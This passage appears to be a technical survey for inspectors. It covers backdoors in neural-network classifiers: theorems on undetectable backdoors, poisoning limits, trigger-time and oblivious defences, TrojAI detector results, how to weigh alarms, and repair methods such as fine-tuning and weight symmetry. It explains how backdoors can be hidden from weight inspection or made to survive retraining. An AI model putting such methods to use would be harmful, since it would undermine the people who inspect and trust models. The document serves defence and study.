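Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define the term by comparing two ways of producing a network. One is an honest training procedure. The other is a malicious procedure that also gives the attacker a secret key for changing the network's answers. A test receives a network from one of the two and has to work out which. Its advantage is

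advantage = |(share of backdoored networks it flags) − (share of clean networks it flags)|.

A test that flags 90% of backdoored networks and 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.8. If it flags 30% of each, its advantage is 0 and its results don't help distinguish them. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage is close to zero for every test of a certain kind.

The kind of undetectability depends on what the test can access. A black-box test can run the network on any input but has no access to its weights. A white-box test has the complete file, including the weights. A backdoor that white-box tests cannot detect is therefore much harder for an attacker to create, and much worse for an inspector.

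It also depends on how long the test may run. Most results concern efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³. Trying all 2ⁿ combinations of n switches is not efficient. For efficient tests, "close to zero" means the advantage shrinks towards zero as the problem grows, so the definition gives no figure for a particular ResNet.

A stronger definition covers every test, even one with unlimited time. The highest advantage any test can reach is the total variation distance between the two populations of networks. If this distance is ε, no detector can have an AUC above ½ + ε − ε²/2, which is 0.595 when ε = 0.1.

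### A hidden direction in random noise

Several of the results rely on a problem from statistics called sparse principal component analysis. An analyst receives t lists of d random numbers each and has to decide between two explanations, which Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, write as

- pure noise: y ~ N(0, I)
- noise with a hidden direction: y ~ N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

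In pure noise, each of the d numbers in a list comes independently from a bell curve with variance 1. In the other case, the lists have slightly more variance, by an amount θ, along a hidden direction v, which has length 1 and only k nonzero coordinates. In a network, a list could be the weights leading into one neuron, and the hidden direction would come from the backdoor.

Suppose d = 512, k = 22, θ = 1 and t = 200. An analyst who knows v can measure the variance along it, which is 2 instead of 1. With 200 lists, the standard error of a variance of 1 is √(2/200) = 0.1, so the difference is obvious. An analyst who doesn't know v might check one coordinate at a time. If v uses its 22 coordinates equally, each has an extra variance of only 1/22 ≈ 0.045, less than half the standard error.

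The analyst could also try every possible set of coordinates. With d = 16 and k = 4 there are 1,820 sets, which a computer can check in a moment. With d = 512 and k = 22 there are about 10³⁸. At a billion billion sets per second, the search would take trillions of years.

This count does not prove that the problem is hard. There are also about 10³⁸ ways to order 34 names, and a computer sorts them instantly because it doesn't have to try each order. A similar shortcut might exist for finding the hidden direction. The claim that no efficient method exists is a conjecture about all possible algorithms, including those nobody has thought of.

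The conjecture applies when k is at most about √d and θ grows more slowly than k√(log d / t). When θ is near this limit, the extra variance in single coordinates starts to stand out from chance fluctuations. In the example, the limit is about 3.9, well above θ = 1, but the conjecture is about growth rates, so we can't use it to draw a firm conclusion about a case of fixed size.

The main support for the conjecture comes from another problem, the planted clique. Someone takes a random network of n people, in which half of all pairs know each other, and secretly makes k of the people all know one another. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can detect this group when k is well below √n. An efficient test for the hidden direction would lead to an efficient test for the group, but nobody has proved either conjecture. Choudhary and colleagues also note that some algorithms find the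 hidden direction faster than trying every set, though still not efficiently. These algorithms limit how strong a guarantee an attacker can get.

### What the impossibility results cover

The 2022 paper has one result for black-box tests and another for white-box tests. Choudhary and colleagues added a result for pretrained image classifiers in May 2026. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa published *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* in July 2026.

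| Result | Tests that fail | Networks | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Efficient tests that only run the network | Any | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Efficient tests with all the weights | One hidden layer, with random first-layer weights that training does not change | Certain lattice problems, or sparse principal component analysis, are hard |
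| Choudhary and colleagues | Efficient tests with all the weights | Image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All tests, up to a small advantage | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | None for undetectability |

The lattice problems concern short distances in regular grids of points with many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on these problems being hard to solve for encryption that should withstand quantum computers, so an efficient method for solving them would also threaten that encryption.

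The black-box result has the widest scope, and it also matters to inspectors who have the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored network and the original differ, so trigger inversion would fail to reconstruct this trigger. However, they did not try to hide the backdoor's mechanism in the file, so someone who examines the network's structure might notice it.

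The white-box result shows that a backdoor can be hidden from someone with all the weights and the training data, but only in very simple networks. It doesn't cover a ResNet, which has many layers and first-layer kernels that change during training. Also, in one of the result's two versions, according to Bogdanov and colleagues, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides, which limits the attacker's advantage.

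### The May result and convolution kernels

Choudhary and colleagues start with an honestly trained classifier, such as an 18-layer ResNet or a vision transformer, and change only its fully connected layers. The convolution kernels stay unchanged, so an inspector could read every kernel correctly and still miss the backdoor. But the theorem does not show that an attacker could hide a backdoor equally well in the kernels, and Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that networks without fully connected layers would need a different argument.

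The choice of clean network for comparison is a second limit. Nobody can write down the exact distribution of weights that ordinary training produces, so Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored network with a noise-adjusted reference, the original network with random noise added to some of its fully connected weights. They prove that, as the layers get wider, no efficient test keeps a constant advantage in telling the two apart.

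They argue that this is a fair comparison because the noise hardly changes the network's predictions, so a sound detector would have to pass the reference as clean. The argument is convincing if the detector judges only behaviour. But an inspector can also ask why a supplier's weights contain unexplained noise. An inspector who has the original public network can see that the supplier changed it. Under the theorem, the inspector still can't tell whether the change includes a backdoor, but can reject the file anyway.

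The experiments also show a gap between the theorem and networks of ordinary size. Noise alone lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, while the backdoor lowered it by up to 9.1 points, from 94.3% to 85.2% for a ResNet that reads house numbers. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test that would separate many of these backdoored networks from their references. It would help much less with the vision transformers, which lost at most 1.4 points, or when an inspector doesn't know what accuracy to expect.

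Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had an average advantage of only 0.12 on these networks. This is weaker evidence that the backdoors are undetectable than it seems. In most settings FeatureRE flagged either every network or none, so there it couldn't have told a network with any kind of backdoor from a clean one.

### The July result and the usual trigger

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a limit on every possible test without relying on any unproved assumption. The first layer of their networks uses fixed random weights to compress n input numbers to m. Ignoring logarithmic factors, no test can have an advantage of more than about √(m/n). If the layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the limit is about 0.1.

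An efficient test can reach roughly that level by adding up the squares of the first layer's weights, a sum that weight-analysis detectors often compute anyway. So the limit protects the attacker only when the compression is strong. In Bogdanov and colleagues' small demonstration with pictures of clothing, n was 784 and m was 256, so √(m/n) was about 0.57. Ignoring the constants in the theorem, that would allow a fairly good test, but they did not calculate the exact distance for this network.

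Their backdoor also does something different from the one on the stop sign. It lets the attacker turn any input into a distant one that produces almost the same output. This could be harmful in a system that compares outputs to decide whether two images match. It is not a trigger that sends images of many classes to one target class. (Here the hardness of lattice problems does matter, since it prevents other people from finding such pairs.)

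The theorem doesn't cover ordinary classifiers. It requires the layers after the first to roughly preserve distances, so that different inputs to those layers can't produce nearly the same output. A final layer that reduces hundreds of features to ten class scores doesn't meet this requirement. The theorem also requires the first layer to have fixed random weights, but ordinary classifiers learn their first-layer kernels.

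### When the attacker controls only the data

In all of these results, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can only poison the data has less freedom. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, assumes that the rule that decides which inputs count as triggered affects training only through the labels.

If a poisoning attack works, the network has learned a rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and learn the rule equally well. So an attacker can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. In Kaneko's experiments on language models, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was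 hard.

Inspectors normally have no triggered examples, so they can't use this to detect the backdoor. It becomes useful after an incident, when a defender has collected some triggered examples and wants to block new triggers of the same kind.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender may have a better chance if they don't have to judge the network in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who receives a network together with one input and must decide whether that input activates a backdoor. They describe this as a game:

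1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean classifier with two classes.
2. Chance picks an input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the clean one on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean classifier with a random input or the backdoored one with the trigger, and has to say which.

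Like Manoj and Blum's guarantee for poisoning, the result depends on a VC dimension, here the largest number of points that the attacker's family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "positive if x is above c" on a number line can give a single point either label, but they can never label the left of two points positive and the right one negative, so their VC dimension is 1. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points in every possible way if the points aren't in a row, but they can't do this for any set of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

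Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can almost always win if ε is much smaller than 1/VC dimension, but not otherwise. To win, the defender trains new classifiers on small random samples labeled by the suspect network, then uses each one to classify the input in question. If most of them disagree with the suspect network, the defender rejects the input.

A sample needs many more examples than the VC dimension to be large enough to learn from. It can have at most about 1/(5ε) examples if it is to probably miss all the inputs whose labels the attacker changed. A sample can meet both conditions only if ε is small enough. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε of one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 examples, and the proof guarantees success about 98.5% of the time.

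For a family with a VC dimension of 10 million, the same guarantee requires ε to be one in ten billion. The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of weights, so surplus parameters weaken this guarantee. They can also increase the memorisation capacity that makes poisoning possible.

The result depends on the trigger being chosen at random. The guarantee does not directly cover a yellow sticker that the attacker picked, because the sticker is not a random draw from ordinary traffic photographs. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who could choose the trigger freely could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor.

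Another obstacle is that the general strategy takes exponential time, although an efficient version exists for any family that an efficient algorithm can learn. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the family of all reasonably small logical circuits. One of these assumptions is that a program can scramble a circuit so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent circuits it came from.

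Decision trees show that defence can be much easier than learning. In a decision tree, an input passes through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million (2²⁰) reaches a leaf that is 20 different questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve such a deep leaf, in either the original tree or the altered one. The defender can reject any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf, which takes no longer than running the tree once. There is no comparable proof for convolutional networks.

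### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) aim for a procedure that gives essentially the same accurate answers whether the network it starts with is clean or backdoored. They compare this approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

Their idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs scattered at random. To compute 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 60, and has the program compute 37 + 60 = 97 and 45 − 60 = 85 (modulo 100). The user then has it add 97 and 85, which gives 82, the right answer. If errors are independent, all three steps are correct 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the time. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes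 the most common answer.

The same approach works on a backdoored network, without access to its weights, if the true labels follow a simple rule. For a linear rule f, f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r), so the correct answers for two other inputs give the answer for x. Goldwasser and colleagues choose the inputs so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. The network is accurate on most such inputs, even if the attacker has corrupted its answer for x.

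Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of this for labels that are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Another version produces a whole clean model if the labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. But whether a photograph shows a stop sign is not a linear function of its pixels, and nobody has shown that it is close to a polynomial or Fourier-heavy function. Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real networks.

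Averaging the network's output over many noisy copies of an image needs less structure. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this prevents small changes to the image from having a large effect, and that it reduces accuracy only slightly if the true labels vary smoothly. It gives no protection against a trigger larger than the noise. According to the 2024 paper, an attacker who targets one particular image can also corrupt the answers for all the images around it, which makes the average stable but wrong.

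### What a passed test shows

A passed test is evidence against the backdoors that the test can catch. Suppose a test flags 95% of networks with a patch trigger and 5% of clean ones. A backdoored network then passes 5% of the time and a clean one 95%, so a pass divides the odds of a patch backdoor by 19. If a backdoor were undetectable, the test would flag networks containing it at the same 5% rate as clean ones, and a pass would leave the odds unchanged.

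The first kind of evidence still has value despite the impossibility results, which prove that certain undetectable backdoors exist but not that the attacks in current use are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected in 2022 that attacks based on poisoned data generally leave traces. But they concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier has to accept some risk of a backdoor, whatever the tests show.

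Retraining a network may not remove a backdoor. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change under further training by gradient descent. An inspector would at least notice that the weights had stayed the same.

The theorems also apply only to what someone can learn from the network itself, so evidence about how the supplier trained it could still help. In principle, a supplier can provide a mathematical proof that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data. The user must also supply the random numbers or check where they came from, because the attacker in the 2022 white-box result tampers only with those numbers. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The user must also specify the whole procedure in advance,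 which doesn't work when they hired the supplier for its expertise. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open.

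## Choosing tests, weighing the result and repairing the network

No test rules out every backdoor, so the inspector has to decide which tests to run, how much to trust an alarm, and whether to accept, repair or reject the network.

### An order of work

The choice of tests depends mainly on what the inspector has:

| Available | Suitable tests | Cost per network | What they catch best | Typical failure |
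|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Raised row in the final layer; channels with high Lipschitz bounds | Seconds | Triggers that work on every class; backdoors concentrated in a few channels | Backdoors spread over many channels; an unknown false-alarm rate for the channel test |
| Weights and reference models | Linear weight classification, DFBScanner, HTell | Usually seconds or less, once the reference models exist | Triggers like those in the reference models | Confident wrong answers on unfamiliar triggers |
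| Weights and a few clean images | Neural Cleanse or K-Arm for patches; FeatureRE or UNICORN for filters and warps | Minutes to days | Triggers that work on nearly any image | Natural triggers in clean networks; triggers for a single source class |
| Query access and a few clean images | DeBackdoor | Many queries | The types of trigger on its list | Every other type |

An inspector who has everything in the table could proceed as follows:

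1. Compare the architecture with the published design, and find out whether the supplier started from a public network. If so, obtain a clean copy and look at which weights changed.
2. Run the fast weight tests and note any class they point to.
3. Search for a trigger, starting with that class. Look for patches first, then for colour filters and warps.
4. Try any trigger on new images and on a clean network trained for a similar task.

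The weight tests come early because they take little compute and can shorten the search. A network that passes step 2 still needs further inspection, since these tests miss whole families of triggers.

If an inspector has clean images but time for only one kind of test, trigger inversion is probably the best choice, because it produces a trigger that the inspector can try out. Reese and colleagues report that one team's trigger inversion had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92 in TrojAI's first four image-classification rounds. Another team's version had AUCs of only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of those rounds, so the implementation evidently matters as much as the general method.

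### Combining detectors

If detectors make different mistakes, a combination should do better than any one of them. The TrojAI evaluators tested this by combining the scores that the best detectors had already produced for each network. They tried a penalised linear regression, which gives each detector a weight and drops those that add little, and a support vector machine, which can fit more complicated patterns.

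On the test networks, where the evaluators apparently fitted the formulas, at least one combination beat every single detector in all nine rounds they studied. The holdout networks from the four image rounds gave a more mixed picture. These are the cross entropies, for which lower is better and a constant answer of "50%" scores 0.69:

| Round | Best single detector | Linear combination | Support vector machine |
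|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| August 2020 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| December 2020 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| February 2021 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |

In August 2020, the linear combination did worse than guessing. Reese and colleagues blame overfitting and suspect that similar detectors reinforced each other's errors. The detectors' scores in that round had an average correlation of 0.86 on the holdout networks, compared with 0.71 in December. But detectors can also agree because they are accurate, and in a later text round with a correlation of 0.84, both combinations beat the best single detector.

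A separate experiment suggests that combining detectors from different teams helps. For the December 2020 round, the evaluators fitted random forests to the scores of 17 detectors from three teams and got a cross entropy of 0.148 on the holdout networks. Five well-chosen detectors, with at least one from each team, did practically as well (0.149), while the best forest limited to one team scored 0.233. The evaluators found the same pattern in the one text round they examined.

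Fitting any of these formulas requires networks already labelled as clean or backdoored. An inspector who has none can only use simple rules, which trade missed backdoors against false alarms. Suppose three tests make independent errors, and each catches 80% of backdoored networks and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If one alarm is enough to flag a network, the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%. If all three tests must agree, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.01%, but the inspector catches only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of backdoored networks.

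### Overfitting and fragile settings

The evaluators also tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on networks from the other rounds. One team's December 2020 detectors did well in their own round but poorly on networks from the rounds before and after. Another team's detectors became more general over time. Its February 2021 versions also did well on the August 2020 networks and passably on the December 2020 ones.

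Within a round, detectors often scored better on the training networks than on the hidden ones. Three early submissions by one team did very well on the training networks and badly on both hidden sets, test and holdout. Test scores were not much better than holdout scores, so the teams had gained little from repeated submissions to the public leaderboard. An inspector should therefore worry most about a detector that has been scored only on its own reference models.

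Reference models should be trained similarly to the suspect network. Reese and colleagues found that the choice among well-known architectures and image sets often had little effect on the detectors' accuracy, but that the number of training epochs (passes through the data), the batch size and the learning rate (the size of each training step) had a significant effect. Detection was less accurate for networks with few classes, and the teams did poorly on newer architectures.

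A detector's own settings can also change its verdict. The evaluators took a weight-statistics detector with an AUC of 0.987 from an object-detection round and varied its six training settings one at a time. For each setting, they tried 128 values within the developers' recommended range, retrained the detector with each value and ran it on 119 networks, which gave 15,232 verdicts per setting.

The detector got 1% of its verdicts wrong in the test that varied the minimum number of samples in each branch of the decision trees, 10% in the test that varied the learning rate, and 21% in the test that varied the number of features each tree could use. In the last test, it flagged 27% of clean networks and missed 14% of backdoored ones. An inspector who guessed the number of features could easily end up with a much worse detector than the published AUC suggests.

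The inspector can fix the detector's settings on reference models before scoring the suspect, then vary them slightly and see whether the verdict changes. In a round on malware in PDF files, one detector generally did worst on the networks whose scores changed most with its settings. An unstable score is therefore a reason to distrust the verdict, even if the original settings gave a confident answer.

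A score of 0.92 also doesn't necessarily mean a 92% chance of a backdoor. One team in the PDF round restricted its detector to two scores, 0 and 0.92, to limit the penalty for confident mistakes. That version had the lowest cross entropy in the round, although another of the team's versions ranked the networks better.

### How much to believe an alarm

About half of the TrojAI networks had backdoors. Nobody knows the share among the networks that people download or buy, but it is presumably far lower, which would make an alarm on one of those networks more likely to be false.

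As an illustration, suppose that 1 network in 1,000 has a backdoor and that a detector catches 95% of backdoored networks and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 networks:

- 100 have a backdoor, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are clean, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are correct. The same detector's alarms would be correct 95% of the time in a collection like TrojAI's, where half the networks have backdoors.

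The general rule uses odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate).

Here the odds rise from 1:999 to 19:999. If a second test with the same rates also flags the network, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the odds rise to 361:999, a probability of 27%. A third such alarm would raise the probability to 87%.

Independence is hard to achieve. Two tests that both look for a raised row in the final layer tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the second test wrongly flags half of the clean networks that the first flagged, and catches 95% of the backdoored ones. Its alarm then multiplies the odds of a backdoor by only 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9, which raises the probability from about 2% to 3.5%. The second test should therefore examine something different, such as the network's response to images if the first test looked only at weights.

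A working trigger may be only weak evidence of a backdoor. Tao and colleagues found working patches in every clean CIFAR-10 network they searched, so finding one hardly changes the odds. A warp that works on almost every image is much stronger evidence, and so is a trigger that works on the suspect network but fails on several clean networks of the same architecture.

Evidence about the supplier changes the starting odds. If 1 in 10 networks from a supplier had backdoors, a single alarm from the same detector would be right 68% of the time.

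An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. In the illustration, it justifies spending a few hours searching for a trigger, but not accusing the supplier. For a network that controls a car, even a 2% chance of a backdoor may be reason enough to choose another supplier.

### Repairing a flagged network

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, or training the network further on clean images. Researchers often assume that the user has clean images amounting to about 5% of the original training set's size. Fine-pruning removes the channels that are least active on clean images, then fine-tunes the network. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the network, then trains the original to match the copy's internal responses. Other methods, such as I-BAU and SAU, find image changes that cause errors and train the network to resist them.

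Reese and colleagues describe two methods from TrojAI that replace more of what the network has learned. Selective amnesia trains the network on clean images with random labels until it has forgotten both the main task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the main task with a small set of correctly labelled images. ETF-FT overwrites the final layer with rows of equal length, with the same angle between every pair (about 96 degrees for ten classes). It then freezes these rows and fine-tunes the rest of the network. This prevents any class from having a raised row and forces the other layers to adapt to the new rows. Both methods seemed to do well in TrojAI.

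If the inspector knows the trigger, the repair can target it. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) proposes fine-tuning the backdoored network on a few more triggered examples to isolate the weight change associated with the trigger, then using the result to try to undo that change while keeping the rest of what the network has learned. This method suits a user who has discovered an attack and recovered some of the triggered images.

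A repair has to remove the backdoor and preserve the main task. TrojAI combined the two in a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ (attack success before) × (clean accuracy after ÷ clean accuracy before).

If a repair lowers the attack success rate from 0.95 to 0.10 and clean accuracy from 0.93 to 0.90, the fidelity is (0.85 ÷ 0.95) × (0.90 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.895 × 0.968 ≈ 0.87. For a network without a backdoor, TrojAI set the first factor to 1, so only the loss of clean accuracy counted.

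Repairs with very different results can have the same fidelity. A repair that removed the backdoor completely but lowered accuracy from 0.93 to 0.805 would also have a fidelity of 0.87. A hospital and a photo app developer might choose differently between the two networks, so the user should look at both accuracy and attack success rate. An inspector who doesn't know the real trigger can measure the attack success rate only with a reconstructed one, and a repair may block the reconstruction but leave the attacker's own trigger working.

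### Repair through weight symmetry

Earlier repair methods looked for a better network on a path between the backdoored network and a fine-tuned copy, but if the two are too similar, every network on the path keeps the backdoor. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) reorder the copy's channels so that they match the original's as badly as possible. This moves the copy's weights far from the original's without changing what the copy computes.

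The two-channel network used earlier, 2 × max(0, 3x) + 5 × max(0, −x), shows why the middle of such a path is useful. Swapping the channels changes the weights from (3, −1) and (2, 5) to (−1, 3) and (5, 2). Averaging the two versions gives the weights (1, 1) and (3.5, 3.5), so the network computes 7 × max(0, x). For x = 1, the output rises from 6 to 7. For x = −1, it falls from 5 to 0. If ordinary inputs are always positive and only the trigger produces negative ones, training on clean data will correct the 7 but provides no signal for restoring the response to the trigger.

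The real method uses a curve instead of a straight line:

θ(t) = (1 − t)² × θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) × θₘ + t² × θ₂.

Here θ₁ is the backdoored network's weights, θ₂ is the reordered copy's weights, and θₘ is a third set of weights that bends the curve. Training adjusts only θₘ, so that networks all along the curve do well on clean images. Peng and colleagues then take the network at t = 0.4, which is 36% θ₁, 48% θₘ and 16% θ₂.

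This network responds much less to the trigger but has also lost clean accuracy. To recover that accuracy, they reorder the new network's channels to match the original as closely as possible, train a second curve between the two and again take the point at t = 0.4. They run the whole procedure three times, with some fine-tuning in between. Each of the six curves takes 200 passes through the clean images, or 1,200 in all. If those images are 5% of the training set, this equals the work of 60 passes through the full set, so the repair could take a good part of the compute used for the original training.

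The hardest backdoor in their tests used a blended picture as its trigger. The table shows results with 1% of the training data poisoned. The fidelity values come from applying TrojAI's formula to the reported rates. ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Repair | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10: attack success (%) | CIFAR-10: fidelity | ImageNet100: clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet100: attack success (%) | ImageNet100: fidelity |
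|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | 94.9 | – | 84.9 | 98.0 | – |
| Fine-pruning | 92.9 | 69.7 | 0.26 | 83.4 | 69.2 | 0.29 |
| ANP | 89.7 | 60.5 | 0.35 | 84.5 | 97.7 | 0.00 |
| SAU | 90.0 | 36.2 | 0.59 | 69.2 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Weight symmetry | 91.1 | 12.5 | 0.84 | 75.9 | 6.4 | 0.84 |

On ImageNet100, SAU and weight symmetry have similar fidelity, but SAU removes more of the backdoor and lowers accuracy by almost 16 points, compared with nine for weight symmetry.

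Peng and colleagues count a repair as successful if the attack success rate ends up below 15%. By that standard, weight symmetry succeeded on all 32 networks in their main comparison. With a limit of 5%, it would have failed on 15 of them. Whether an attack success rate of 12% is acceptable depends on how often the attacker can try, because someone who can present many different images to a face-recognition system may need only one success.

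A low rate right after repair also doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that several leading methods leave a dormant remnant that later training can revive.

### What repair costs a clean network

Since most alarms may be false, the inspector also needs to know what a repair does to a network without a backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, measured this for eight methods. For each backdoored network, they trained a twin in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images out of 50,000, too few for the backdoor to work. They then applied the same repair to both. For a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, the average losses of clean accuracy, in percentage points, were:

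| Repair | Loss on the clean twin | Loss on the backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.13 | 1.01 |
| NAD | 0.33 | 2.10 |
| Fine-pruning | 1.05 | −0.22 |
| Neural Cleanse, with repair | 1.31 | 1.53 |
| ANP | 2.49 | 6.50 |
| SAU | 2.70 | 1.39 |
| I-BAU | 5.70 | 3.85 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 33.2 | 9.4 |

Anti-backdoor learning, which tries to make the network unlearn suspicious examples, ruined most of the clean twins. The loss of accuracy also depends on how many clean images the user has. In another test, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points with all of it.

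If the network has a backdoor with probability p, the expected loss is

(1 − p) × (loss on a clean network) + p × (loss on a backdoored network).

With p = 0.02, as after the illustrative alarm, the expected drop is 0.98 × 0.13 + 0.02 × 1.01 ≈ 0.15 points for fine-tuning and about 5.7 points for I-BAU. The drop from fine-tuning is small enough that a user could fine-tune every flagged network, and even every network that passes.

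But fine-tuning often fails to remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning, NAD and fine-pruning each removed the patch backdoor from all 11 networks, but on four other kinds of backdoor, including a blended picture and a reflection, the three methods together succeeded in only 1 of 69 attempts. A backdoor counted as removed if the attack success rate was at most 5%. Even the result for patches depends on the training. When Xu and colleagues used a different training set-up with a similar patch, fine-tuning removed the backdoor from only one network in eight.

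They also found a fault in how researchers compare repairs. BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, trains most of its networks with a learning rate that falls over time, which usually improves the final accuracy. For three of its 16 attacks, the rate never falls because training ends before the first scheduled reduction. The resulting networks are under-trained, so fine-tuning makes them more accurate and the repair seems to have no downside.

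To confirm the cause, Xu and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule. On clean networks trained with the settings for a warping attack, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. With a falling learning rate, the same repairs lowered it by 0.78 points. When they trained the networks for the patch attack with the faulty schedule, repair went from slightly lowering accuracy to raising it by 2.08 points. A rise in accuracy after repair is therefore a sign of unfinished training and isn't evidence that the repair removed anything.

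### Do fewer parameters make a network safer?

If surplus parameters help hide a backdoor, a user might try to remove the surplus by pruning the network, training a smaller one to imitate it, or asking the supplier for a smaller architecture.

Pruning alone has a poor record of removing backdoors. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the shrinking network lost its main task before it lost the backdoor. Pruning is unreliable even when combined with fine-tuning, a method called fine-pruning. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, fine-pruning brought the attack success rate below 15% on only 9 of the 32 networks, and in one of those the backdoor had never worked. Most of the successes were against backdoors triggered by patches.

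Distillation trains a student network to imitate the suspect one. The student trains on clean images and never sees the trigger, so the hope is that it will copy the main task without the backdoor. NAD uses a version of this idea. It reliably removed patch backdoors in Xu and colleagues' main experiment but failed on other triggers, so imitation on clean images is not always enough. The NAD student also starts from the backdoored weights. Starting from random weights would probably be safer, but these tests did not include that.

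Distillation may be more useful for detection. Reese and colleagues describe a method that distils several students from the suspect network and compares the size of their weights with the suspect's. If the suspect has a backdoor, the students tend to differ from it. Reese and colleagues call this one of TrojAI's most successful methods for cases with few or no reference models.

The evidence on smaller architectures is mixed. In a round with game-playing agents, the evaluators measured how well eight detectors classified 80 networks of different sizes. The detectors were right about 95% of the time for shallow networks and 84% for deeper ones, which fits the idea that extra layers help to hide a backdoor. But they were right only 85% of the time for narrow networks and 94% for wider ones, the opposite of what we would expect from the capacity argument. These agents are different from image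 classifiers, and other features of the networks may have contributed to these differences in accuracy.

*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) describes backdoors that become active only after someone compresses the network, so the inspector should test the compressed file that will run.

A smaller network takes less compute to run and is easier to test, which are good reasons to prefer it. But this evidence doesn't justify counting pruning or a low parameter count as protection against backdoors.

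### Checks outside the weights

Some of the most useful evidence comes from outside the network. Reese and colleagues recommend combining tests with careful data selection, checks on the network's origin, and monitoring during use.

A digital signature is the easiest of these checks to run. The supplier signs the file, and the recipient's software confirms that nobody has altered it since. This protects against tampering on a download site and a common trick in which an attacker adds a backdoor to a public network and re-uploads it under a similar name. It does not help if the file already contained the backdoor when the supplier signed it. An employee with legitimate access could have planted it, or the supplier could have unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

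A provenance record covers more of the network's history. It should list the training data, the public network the supplier started from, the training program and the people who could change the weights. The inspector can check some of this; for example, if the supplier says it retrained only the final layer of a public network, all the other weights should be identical to the public version. Most of the record is harder to verify, and an honest supplier can still list a poisoned data set. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public data and networks that modern AI development relies on.

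The most thorough option is to retrain the network from random weights on data that the user trusts, which removes anything the supplier did to the weights. Retraining is expensive and only as safe as the data and software used. In Li and Liu's experiments, 160 poisoned images were enough for a successful attack. One per cent of the ImageNet training set is about 12,800 images, so a user who had checked 99% of it could still miss enough poisoned images for an attack. Starting from a public network would save time but could introduce a backdoor from that network.

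A user who can't fully retrain the network may still be able to train a few smaller networks on trusted images for a similar task. These networks don't have to be good enough to use. The inspector can compare their accuracy on each class with that of the suspect network and try any reconstructed trigger on them.

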